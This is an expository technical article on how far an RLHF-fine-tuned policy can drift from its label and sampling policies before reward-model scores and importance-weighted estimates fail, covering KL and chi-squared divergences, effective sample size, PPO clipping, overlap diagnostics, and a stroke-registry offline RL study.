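# How far a fine-tuned policy can drift before its reward and advantage estimates become unreliable

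## Two kinds of drift and the numbers that measure them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model towards responses that people prefer. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example responses. They ask people to compare pairs of its responses, and use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. Then they adjust the language model step by step so that its responses score higher. In this last stage the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

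The reward model learned from responses that an earlier policy generated. Each policy update also relies on averages over a batch of responses, which may come from an earlier policy too, though usually a much more recent one. As training moves the policy away from these earlier versions, the reward model's scores can become wrong and the batch averages can become unreliable. Most of the tools for measuring this drift come from importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another.

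### How a reward model learns from pairs

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a well-known early example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) asked hired labellers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. They built their reward model by taking a language model trained to write summaries and adding a layer that outputs a single number.

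The link between that number and a human choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

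$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. A one-point lead costs 0.31 when the person agreed with the ranking and 1.31 when they did not. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only differences between scores matter: adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward therefore has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

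The labels are noisy. In the summary project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The loss is also an average over the labelled pairs, which matters more for drift than the noise does. A mistake about a kind of response that appears in one pair in a thousand adds almost nothing to the average, so training does little to correct it. The mistake does no harm as long as such responses stay rare.

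How rare they are depends on the label policy, the policy whose responses went to the labellers. In the textbook version, this is a single model produced by imitation training. Stiennon and colleagues instead mixed several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and human-written summaries, and updated the mixture as the project went on.

### How the scores train the policy

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then changes the policy's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. "Above average" has an exact meaning here. The advantage of a response is its score minus the average score that the policy would get on the same prompt:

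$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The update follows the policy gradient, $\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$. The term $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the response $y$ more probable. The advantage $A(x,y)$ scales the step in that direction and reverses it when the advantage is negative.

The exact value of $V(x)$ is unknown, so every method has to estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains an additional network to predict it. Newer methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead sample several responses to the same prompt and use the group's mean reward as the baseline. Both approaches estimate the advantage from sampled responses, so any flaw in the sample also affects the estimate.

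### Two older policies

The current policy can therefore drift from both the label policy, which may be thousands of updates old, and the sampling policy, which generated the responses in the current batch. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, so from the second step on, the policy already differs slightly from the one that generated its data. The lag is longer in systems that generate and train at the same time.

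Drift from the label policy can make the reward model unreliable. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more labels on that policy's responses would not solve the problem. With unlimited pairs from the label policy, training finds the reward model that best fits human choices on that policy's responses. A different reward model would generally fit best on a later policy's responses, and the two typically coincide only at the first update. The argument assumes that no available reward model can match human preferences exactly. If one could, training on unlimited data would in principle find it, and it would stay accurate however far the policy drifted. The assumption seems safe for any reward model built so far.

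Drift from the sampling policy can make the advantage estimate and the gradient computed from it unreliable. Even if the scores are correct, the current policy would generate the scored responses in different proportions.

Common vocabulary hides the difference. In their survey, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, define on-policy learning as updating a model on responses sampled from its current version, with feedback computed on those responses, and they list RLHF as a standard example. The definition concerns where the responses come from. It leaves open where the reward model came from. A run that generates fresh responses for every update, uses them once and throws them away is perfectly on-policy, and after enough updates it can still be very far from its label policy. Fresh sampling is no remedy for that, since it presents the reward model with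 exactly the responses that were rare or absent in its training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, start from this situation: their responses come from the current policy at every step, and they expect a fixed reward model to grow "increasingly miscalibrated" all the same. (They take this from earlier work and do not measure it themselves.)

The opposite combination can occur early in a run, when a policy is still close to its label policy but trains on responses that are several updates old. When a program checks the answers, as in much training on mathematics and code, there is no label policy, so the only drift is from the sampling policy.

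### Measuring the distance on three responses

The same few numbers measure both kinds of drift. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The "old" policy in the table can be either the label policy or the sampling policy, and the scores come from a reward model.

| Response | Old probability | New probability | Importance weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
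| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |

The importance weight is the new probability divided by the old one:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(y)\,f(y)].$$

The identity on the right is the reason for using the weight. The average score is 0.6 under the old policy and 1.3 under the new one. Someone who has only old responses can still recover the 1.3 by multiplying each score by its weight before averaging: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.3. The advantages also change with the policy that supplies the average, and response B's changes sign, because its score is 0.4 above the old average and 0.3 below the new one. For a real response of many tokens (the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time), the weight is the product of each token's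 probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

The correction is exact on average, but it has a cost in precision, which depends on how uneven the weights are. The usual measure of unevenness is their second moment under the old policy, the average squared weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2] = 0.5\times 0.16 + 0.4\times 0.5625 + 0.1\times 25 = 0.08 + 0.225 + 2.5 = 2.805.$$

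Response C accounts for 2.5 of the 2.805, though the old policy generated it only one time in ten. Since the weights always average 1, subtracting 1 from the second moment gives their variance, which is also the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old:

$$\chi^2(\text{new}, \text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2] - 1 = 1.805.$$

For a batch of $N$ responses with weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the effective sample size (ESS) is

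$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

*Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that the effective sample size (ESS) lies between 1, when a single response has all the weight, and $N$, when all weights are equal. In large samples, it approaches $N$ divided by the second moment of the weights. The ESS fraction in the example is 1/2.805, or about 0.36, so 1,000 old responses have an effective sample size of about 357.

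According to *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016), the ESS is meant to be the number of samples drawn directly from the new distribution that would give an equally efficient estimate. In reinforcement learning, the estimate of interest is the gradient. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the gradient's variance as the variance of one response's contribution divided by the ESS, provided that the weights and the contributions are only weakly correlated. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that the ESS cannot determine how accurate the estimate of a particular quantity will be. In the three-response example, the plain weighted mean score of 1,000 old responses is only about as precise as the mean of 71 fresh ones, because the response with the highest score also has the largest weight. Dividing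 by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ (the self-normalised estimate) raises the figure to about 442, but adds a small bias that shrinks as the batch grows. The ESS of 357 falls between the two. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the measure to a 1992 technical report by Kong and notes that people have sometimes misused it.

The distance that developers most often watch during training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log probability ratio between two distributions. It depends on which of the two supplies the average:

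$$\text{KL}(\text{new}, \text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right] = 0.2\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.75 + 0.5\ln 5 = 0.54 \text{ nats},$$

$$\text{KL}(\text{old}, \text{new}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{new}}}\right] = 0.5\ln 2.5 + 0.4\ln 1.33 + 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.41 \text{ nats}.$$

KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. KL(new, old) grows large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one almost never took, and KL(old, new) grows large in the reverse case. KL(new, old) is more relevant to both kinds of drift because the danger comes from actions that the new policy takes often but that have little or no old data.

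It is still a blunter instrument than the chi-squared divergence. The two obey the inequality

$$e^{\text{KL}(\text{new},\,\text{old})} \le 1 + \chi^2(\text{new}, \text{old}),$$

which *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) derives from Jensen's inequality. In the example it reads 1.71 ≤ 2.805. A KL of 0.54 nats therefore rules out an ESS fraction above 0.59, but it guarantees no minimum. Consider a response with an old probability of one in a million and a new probability of one in a hundred, while everything else stays in proportion. The KL divergence is a modest 0.08 nats, and the ESS fraction is about 1%.

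### Two ways of holding the policy back

Both standard restraints on drift use these quantities, and they measure from different starting points. The KL-penalised objective restrains drift from a fixed reference policy, often the same as the label policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many score points are subtracted per nat of KL divergence. Going from the old policy to the new one in the example gains 0.7 points and adds 0.54 nats, so the move raises the penalized score as long as $\beta$ is below about 1.3. Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to each response, subtracting $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from its score. Response C, with a log ratio of 1.61, would lose $1.61\beta$ points, while response A, which has become less likely and has a log ratio of −0.92, would gain $0.92\beta$.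 Averaged over the new policy's responses, the log ratios equal the same 0.54 nats.

The KL penalty has had two purposes from the start. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it stops the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The second purpose depends on the assumption that the reward model's scores stay accurate as long as the KL divergence is small. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common as training has shifted towards rewards that a program can verify, because many developers switch it off for that kind of training.

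Clipping restrains drift from the sampling policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on one batch without letting the policy run away from the data. With $w_t$ as the importance weight of a single action (for a language model, a token) and $A_t$ as its advantage, PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

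where the clip function replaces any weight outside the interval by the nearest endpoint. With their suggested $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good action has become more than 20% likelier than it was, or a bad one more than 20% less likely, its term goes flat and stops contributing to the gradient. Because of the minimum, the rule ignores a large change in probability when the change would make the objective look better, and counts it when it makes the objective look worse. The result is a deliberately pessimistic lower bound on the unclipped objective.

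On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best penalty on KL divergence from the sampling policy averaged 0.74, and training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. These results strongly support some limit on drift, but they come from small networks choosing motor commands, a very different setting from a language model generating thousands of tokens per response.

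### How an estimate fails

With the three responses it is possible to watch an estimate fail in each of the ways that matter for drift.

Suppose that the reward model's score of 2 for response C is a mistake and an accurate score would be 0. If labellers saw pairs of independent draws from the old policy, only 18% of the pairs would compare C with a different response, so the mistake could easily remain after the reward model is trained. It inflates the average score by 0.2 under the old policy and by 1 under the new one. The proxy reward, which is the one available during policy training, rises from 0.6 to 1.3 while the true average falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a small example of overoptimization. Sampling more responses from the new policy would make the estimate of the proxy average more precise but would not correct the error.

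The average can be too noisy. A batch of ten old responses has a 0.35 probability of containing no C. If such a batch has six As and four Bs, the self-normalised estimate is 0.56, while the true average is 1.3. The ESS is 9.1 out of 10 even though the estimate is far off, because the weights in the batch are fairly even. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.54 when they should average 1. If C appears once, with five As and four Bs, the ESS drops to 3.6 and the C response has half the total weight. A larger batch would fix this problem, if it is practical to collect one large enough.

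Finally, the weighted or clipped quantity may no longer be the one we want to estimate. If we treat each response as a single action and compute its advantage from the old average of 0.6, moving to the new policy gains 0.7 points. The PPO objective with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives a gain of 0.048, because it clips C's weight from 5 to 1.2 and raises A's from 0.4 to 0.8. More data would reduce the noise in this estimate but would not bring it closer to 0.7. The terms for A and C are flat, so only B still moves the policy. The update makes B more likely, even though B now scores below the new policy's average. Near a weight of 1, the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order, so they differ little when the policy has taken only small steps.

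## How many old samples it takes to evaluate a new policy

Suppose a developer has $N$ scored responses that an old policy wrote to one prompt, and wants to estimate the average score of a new policy from them. In reinforcement learning, this is called off-policy evaluation, and it is usually used when running the new policy is impractical. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) gives the examples of robotics and medicine, where trying an untested policy can be risky or unethical. A language model can generate new responses easily, but scoring them may be expensive or slow if the scores come from people or from a long task. The same arithmetic matters for training, because a gradient computed from old responses is also a weighted average. For now, we assume the scores are correct, so the only question is how many old responses the estimate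 needs.

### The variance of the weighted average

The estimate multiplies each score by its importance weight and averages:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,r(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{old}}.$$

Its expected value is the new policy's true average, $J$. The responses are independent draws, so its variance is the variance of a single term divided by $N$:

$$\text{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2r^2] - J^2\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[w\,r^2] - J^2\Big).$$

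The second form shows that a response reduces precision most when the new policy generates it often and its weight is large.

In the three-response example, the bracketed term is 10.225 − 1.69 = 8.535 for old responses and 0.61 for fresh ones, which is why 1,000 old responses were worth only about 71 fresh ones.

If every score is 1, the estimate is the average weight, which has an expected value of 1 and a variance of exactly $\chi^2(\text{new},\text{old})/N$ (Sanz-Alonso, 2016, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*). For scores between $-R$ and $R$, the variance is at most $R^2(1+\chi^2)/N$. So a sample of about $R^2(1+\chi^2)/\epsilon^2$ old responses, called the chi-squared count, is always enough for a standard error of $\epsilon$.

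The plain weighted average has an awkward property for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. Subtracting 1 from all three scores in the example changes nothing about the policies, yet it cuts the 8.535 to 2.49. The self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights, does not depend on where the zero is. Its large-sample variance is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2(r-J)^2]/N$, or $1.38/N$ here. (Doubly robust estimation goes further and weights only the gap between each score and a prediction of it.)

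### The exp(KL) theorem

A small variance is sufficient but not necessary for a good estimate. An estimate can be accurate in 999 batches out of 1,000 and still have an enormous variance because of the remaining one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, therefore worked out how many samples are needed for a small error with high probability, and found that it takes roughly $\exp(\text{KL}(\text{new},\text{old}))$.

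Write $L$ for the KL divergence and let $Y$ be a response drawn from the new policy, so that $L$ is the average of $\log w(Y)$. If $N = e^{L+t}$ for some $t \ge 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat J - J| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r^2]}\,\Big(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P(\log w(Y) > L + t/2)}\Big).$$

In the other direction, suppose that $N = e^{L-t}$ and that every score is 1, so that the right answer is 1. Then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

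$$P(\hat J \ge 1-\delta) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P(\log w(Y) \le L - t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

With too few samples, the estimate is very probably too low. A similar pair of bounds holds for the self-normalised estimate.

The reason is easiest to see when $\log w(Y)$ stays close to its average. A typical response from the new policy is about $e^L$ times less likely under the old one, so it takes about $e^L$ old draws to find one like it. With far fewer draws, the batch contains almost nothing that the new policy would write, and reweighting can't supply the missing responses.

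That closeness to the average is the theorem's main condition, and both bounds include a term that accounts for cases where it fails. Suppose a policy writes 100 tokens, each either "heads" or "tails". The old policy chooses heads with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.7. (Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same numbers for two binomial distributions.) The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so $e^L$ is about 3,700. The standard deviation of $\log w(Y)$ is 3.9, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 50 in either direction. As responses get longer, $L$ grows in proportion to their length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. The standard deviation is 47% of $L$ at 100 tokens and under 5% at 10,000. The cut-off is therefore sharp on a logarithmic scale for large systems, but the transition can easily span a factor of 50 in the number of samples.

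*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens inside that window. It shows that, over a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimated total weight converges to the truth if and only if $w(Y)/N$ goes to zero in probability, where $Y$ again comes from the new policy. The sample must therefore be large compared with the weights of nearly all new responses, including those with above-average weights. If the fluctuations of $\log w(Y)$ can be arbitrarily large relative to their typical size, as with a bell curve, $\log N$ must exceed $L$ by many times that size. In the coin example, about one new response in 20 has a weight above 3 million, so the estimate is only starting to improve at a sample size of 3,700.

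The theorem establishes the right exponent, but its explicit bound is too loose for choosing a sample size. In the coin example, the bound guarantees an average error of 20% on the total weight only at around 100 billion samples, while by the variance formula, 70 million are enough for a 20% standard error. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find optimal error bounds.

The chi-squared count has a different exponent because it uses a different average of the same weights. Under the new policy, $e^{\text{KL}}$ is the geometric mean of the weights and $1+\chi^2$ is their ordinary mean. A few very large weights can raise the ordinary mean far more than the geometric mean. In the coin example, the geometric mean is 3,700 and the ordinary mean is 2.8 million.

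### Two policies at the same KL

The gap between the two means depends on the shape of the weight distribution, which the KL divergence does not determine. Two cases with exact formulas show how much the shape matters.

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the old policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, a response that outscores a fraction $u$ of the old policy's output has weight $nu^{n-1}$. Integrating over $u$ gives

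$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2] = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

No weight can exceed $n$. For large $n$, the weights of the new responses are spread almost evenly between 0 and $n$, so their arithmetic mean (about $n/2$) is close to their geometric mean (about $n/e$).

In the other case, the log weights follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Because the weights must average 1 under the old policy, the KL divergence is $\sigma^2/2$ and the second moment of the weights is $e^{\sigma^2}$, or $e^{2\text{KL}}$. The ESS fraction is then $e^{-2\text{KL}}$, the square of $e^{-\text{KL}}$, which is the highest fraction possible at that KL divergence.

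| KL(new, old) | Highest possible ESS fraction | Best-of-$n$ | Gaussian log weights | Old responses for an ESS of 100: best-of-$n$ / Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.37 | 0.31 ($n$ = 6) | 0.14 | 330 / 740 |
| 5 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0050 ($n$ = 402) | 0.000045 | 20,000 / 2.2 million |
| 10 nats | 0.000045 | 0.000033 ($n$ = 60,000) | 0.000000002 | 3 million / 49 billion |

The difference is a factor of about two at 1 nat and about 16,000 at 10 nats. A dashboard that shows only the KL divergence would show the same value for both policies.

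A fine-tuned language model is probably closer to the Gaussian case than to best-of-$n$, because the log weight of a response is a sum over many tokens, and sums of many small terms tend towards a bell curve. The coin example is also closer to the Gaussian case. At 8.2 nats, its ESS fraction is 4 in 10 million, compared with 0.7 in 10 million from the Gaussian formula and 2 in 10,000 for best-of-$n$.

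*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng et al., 2026) uses the ceiling $N e^{-\text{KL}}$ on the ESS to decide how quickly to discount old training responses. It assumes the KL divergence grows in proportion to gradient steps, which makes the discount exponential in a response's age. The real exponent may be twice as large, but this does little harm because the decay rate is tuned by hand. The proportional growth is a bigger assumption, which the paper calls a heuristic.

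### One quantity behind both counts

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, show how the KL and chi-squared counts fit together. They start from the coverage at $M$, the probability that a response from the new policy has a weight of at least $M$. Adding up the coverage at every level from 0 to $M$ gives what they call the integrated coverage, which equals the new policy's average weight after capping each weight at $M$:

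$$\text{ICov}_M = \int_0^M P(w(Y) \ge t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\min(w, M)].$$

If $M$ is large enough that $\text{ICov}_M/M \le \epsilon$, then $M/\epsilon$ old samples are enough, up to constant factors, to estimate the total weight to within a fraction $\epsilon$. In some cases, no method can do it with fewer. For a bounded positive reward, Block and Shetty give a similar guarantee with $w\,r/J$ in place of $w$.

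The condition works because $\text{ICov}_M/M$ is the sum of two sources of error. The first is the share of the new policy's responses with weights above $M$, which the sample may miss altogether. The second comes from noise in the remaining weights, which contribute at most $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[w;\,w\le M]/N$ to the variance. With $N = M/\epsilon$, this is at most $\epsilon^2$.

If the chi-squared divergence is finite and $\epsilon$ is small, capping makes little difference. The condition then gives $M \approx (1+\chi^2)/\epsilon$, and the sample size is the familiar $(1+\chi^2)/\epsilon^2$. If we know only the KL divergence, the guarantee weakens to about $\exp(c\,\text{KL}/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ for some constant $c$, so halving $\epsilon$ doubles the exponent. This is much larger than $\exp(\text{KL})$ because it has to cover every pair of policies with that divergence. For example,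 suppose the new policy puts a tenth of its probability on responses with weight $e^{100}$ and leaves everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is about 10 nats, but no feasible sample from the old policy would contain any of those responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis's condition rules this case out because the log weights are far from their average.

At 10 nats, leaving out constant factors, an estimate to within 50% takes about 120,000 old responses for either policy. An estimate to within 10% takes 3 million for best-of-$n$ and about 210 million for the Gaussian case. So the KL divergence is a fair guide to how many responses a rough estimate takes, at least for policies like these two, but the number needed for a more precise one depends on the upper tail of the weights. For the Gaussian case at 10%, the chi-squared count would be 49 billion, which is still more than 200 times too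 high.

### The curse of horizon

A response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so overlap is hard to preserve over long responses. The variance of a product of $T$ ratios can grow exponentially with $T$, a problem that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. Dividing by the sum of the weights often reduces the variance but generally does not remove the exponential growth.

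If the tokens were independent, the second moments of their importance weights would multiply, and so would their ESS fractions. An ESS fraction of 0.99 per token would fall to $0.99^{500} = 0.0066$ over 500 tokens, so 1,000 old responses would be worth between six and seven samples from the new policy. Over 2,000 tokens, the fraction would be about 2 in a billion. The KL divergence would grow only linearly, at roughly 0.005 nats per token, reaching 2.5 nats after 500 tokens and 10 after 2,000, in line with the Gaussian column of the table.

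Real tokens depend on the ones before them, but independence is not essential to the argument. Averaging over the last token first gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w_{1:T}^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[w_{1:T-1}^2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w_T^2 \mid \text{earlier tokens}]\Big].$$

If the inner factor is at least 1/0.99 after every possible beginning of the response, the ESS fraction is at most $0.99^T$. This bound assumes that the drift is spread over the whole response. If only 10 of 500 tokens have drifted, the fraction is still 0.90.

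Off-policy evaluation has two ways to shorten the product of weights, but neither helps much here. One is a step-wise estimate, described by Jiang and Li, that multiplies each reward only by the weights of the actions up to that point. This reduces the variance when rewards arrive along the way, but a reward model usually gives one score at the end of a response, which has to be multiplied by the weights of all the actions.

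Liu and colleagues weight individual states instead of whole histories. They illustrate this with an agent on a ring of states that can step clockwise or anticlockwise. The old policy steps clockwise with a certain probability, and the new one steps anticlockwise with the same probability. The variance of whole-history weights grows exponentially with the length of the history. But by symmetry both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so it is enough to weight each step by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's.

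The method helps because many different histories can lead to the same state. In text generation, each state has only one history, because the state is the whole text so far. Ma and colleagues, for example, define it as the complete conversation history. The ratio of two policies' probabilities of producing a given opening text is exactly the product of the token weights up to that point, so the method doesn't avoid the long product. Jiang and Li treat problems whose state is the full history as the hardest case for evaluation.

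### When a sample hides its own failure

A batch can appear normal and still give a badly wrong average, as the ten responses without a C did. The usual error estimate does little to reveal the error, because it depends on the same large weights that may be missing from the sample.

In a batch of 1,000 old responses from the coin example, there is about a 65% chance that none has 67 or more heads, though the new policy writes such responses 78% of the time. In batches without them, the weights average about 0.22 when they should average 1. The standard error computed from such a batch is typically around 0.1, so the true value is about seven or eight standard errors away. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran this case with up to a million samples, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even where the actual error was large.

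They also proved a general version. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have dropped below it, and that size does not depend on the two distributions. A test based on the estimated variance can therefore indicate success at a sample size unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. The theorem is mainly of theoretical interest, since for a tolerance of 0.1 the sample size is about $10^{303}$.

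Sanz-Alonso's paper seems to contain an accidental example. It compares the sample sizes required under the KL and chi-squared divergences when the new distribution is a standard normal shifted by $m$, and it estimates the chi-squared divergence from 100 million random draws. For a shift of 3.5, the table gives a requirement of about 10,000, but the exact divergence, $e^{12.25} - 1$, leads to about 173,000. A shortfall of that size would be expected if the draws came from the unshifted distribution, because the second moment then depends mostly on draws near 7, and 100 million draws from a standard normal seldom include one above 6.

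A better diagnostic should not itself be an importance sampling estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest using the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated batches, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. The share always lies between 0 and 1, so repeated simulation can estimate its average accurately. They prove that this average must be small when the estimate has converged, and in the coin example it correctly flags the sample sizes where the estimated standard deviation is misleading. The drawback is the amount of simulation required, since they used 500 repetitions for every sample size they tested.

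The Pareto $k$ diagnostic needs only one batch. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights in the batch (the top 94 out of 1,000, for example). The fitted shape parameter $k$ measures how heavy the tail is. When $k$ is positive, only moments of order below $1/k$ are finite, so the variance is finite if $k$ is below 0.5. The method also replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve, which makes estimates usable up to a $k$ of about 0.7. As a rule of thumb, the minimum sample size is $10^{1/(1-k)}$, which gives 100 for a $k$ of 0.5, about 2,200 for 0.7, and 10 billion for 0.9.

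A language model's weights are always bounded if the responses have a maximum length and the old policy gives every token some probability. Their variance is then finite and their true tail is not heavy, but the bound doesn't make an estimate reliable if no sample comes near it. $k$ is still useful here because it describes how the weights behave at the sample size in hand. Vehtari and colleagues tested a similar situation by taking 10,000 draws and raising the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. The weights were bounded in every case, but by 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight. In high dimensions $k$ rose above 0.7, correctly indicating the failure.

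All of these checks miss behaviour that doesn't appear in the batch. In an example adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the old policy picks uniformly from a million possible responses, while the new policy gives one of them half of its probability and splits the rest evenly among the others. A batch of 1,000 old responses will miss the favoured response 99.9% of the time. Every weight in the batch is then 0.5, the ESS is a perfect 1,000, the largest share is 0.001, and there is no tail to fit a Pareto curve to. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and self-normalisation removes it. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this type of case but report that they have not encountered it in their simulations and applications, except with very small samples. That is only moderately reassuring for reinforcement learning, where an optimiser can raise the probability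 of a rare response because it scores well.

Language models allow a more direct check, because we can sample from the new policy even when scoring its responses is expensive. The condition Beh and colleagues derived concerns the weights of new responses, which we can compute from the two models' probabilities alone. In the example with a million responses, half of all new draws would have a weight of about 500,000, so five draws would have a 97% chance of including at least one of these. About 300 draws give a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that makes up 1% of the new policy's output. Behaviours much rarer than that can distort the average reward only if their scores are extreme.

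## A stroke registry in which the overlap check failed

Medical records pose the same problem as old responses, except that nobody can run the new policy to check the answer. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used reinforcement learning to look for better drug treatment after a stroke. It drew on a registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 South Korean hospitals, and its main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The old policy is the doctors' actual drug choices, and the new policy is a learned rule for choosing drugs.

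Each case has two treatment decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Each decision has six options, from no medication to combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins. Doctors used some options far more than others. At discharge, 59% of patients received dual antiplatelet therapy and 2.5% received an anticoagulant alone. The reward comes mainly from the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A one-point change in the score changes the reward by 0.167.

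Rhee trained the policy with conservative Q-learning, which predicts the reward that will follow each treatment and lowers its predictions for treatments that rarely appear in the data. Rhee then estimated the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which uses a separate model to predict the reward if the new policy makes all later decisions. FQE needs no importance weights, but it extrapolates wherever the data contain few examples of a treatment.

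### An apparent benefit and its disappearance

FQE estimated the learned policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014), or about 4% of a Rankin point. When the reward also included a penalty for early neurological deterioration, the estimated difference rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Rhee suspected that the estimates mixed the effect of treatment with the effect of severity, because sicker patients receive different drugs and recover less well whichever drugs they receive. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict the three-month outcome from 743 patient characteristics, excluding treatment, and used only the unexplained part of the outcome as the reward. The advantage fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.13). Adjusting the deterioration penalty in the same way left an advantage of 0.0025 (p = 0.29). For one-year outcomes, the same adjustment reduced the advantage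 from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

The confidence intervals before and after adjustment overlap, so the fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033 is weak evidence by itself. A comparison of all four combinations of adjusted and unadjusted rewards is more convincing. In that comparison, adjusting the final outcome lowered the estimate by 0.0101 on average (p = 0.001). The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, at most 27% by Rhee's calculation. Correcting for a 27% loss raises the adjusted estimate from 0.0033 to only 0.0045.

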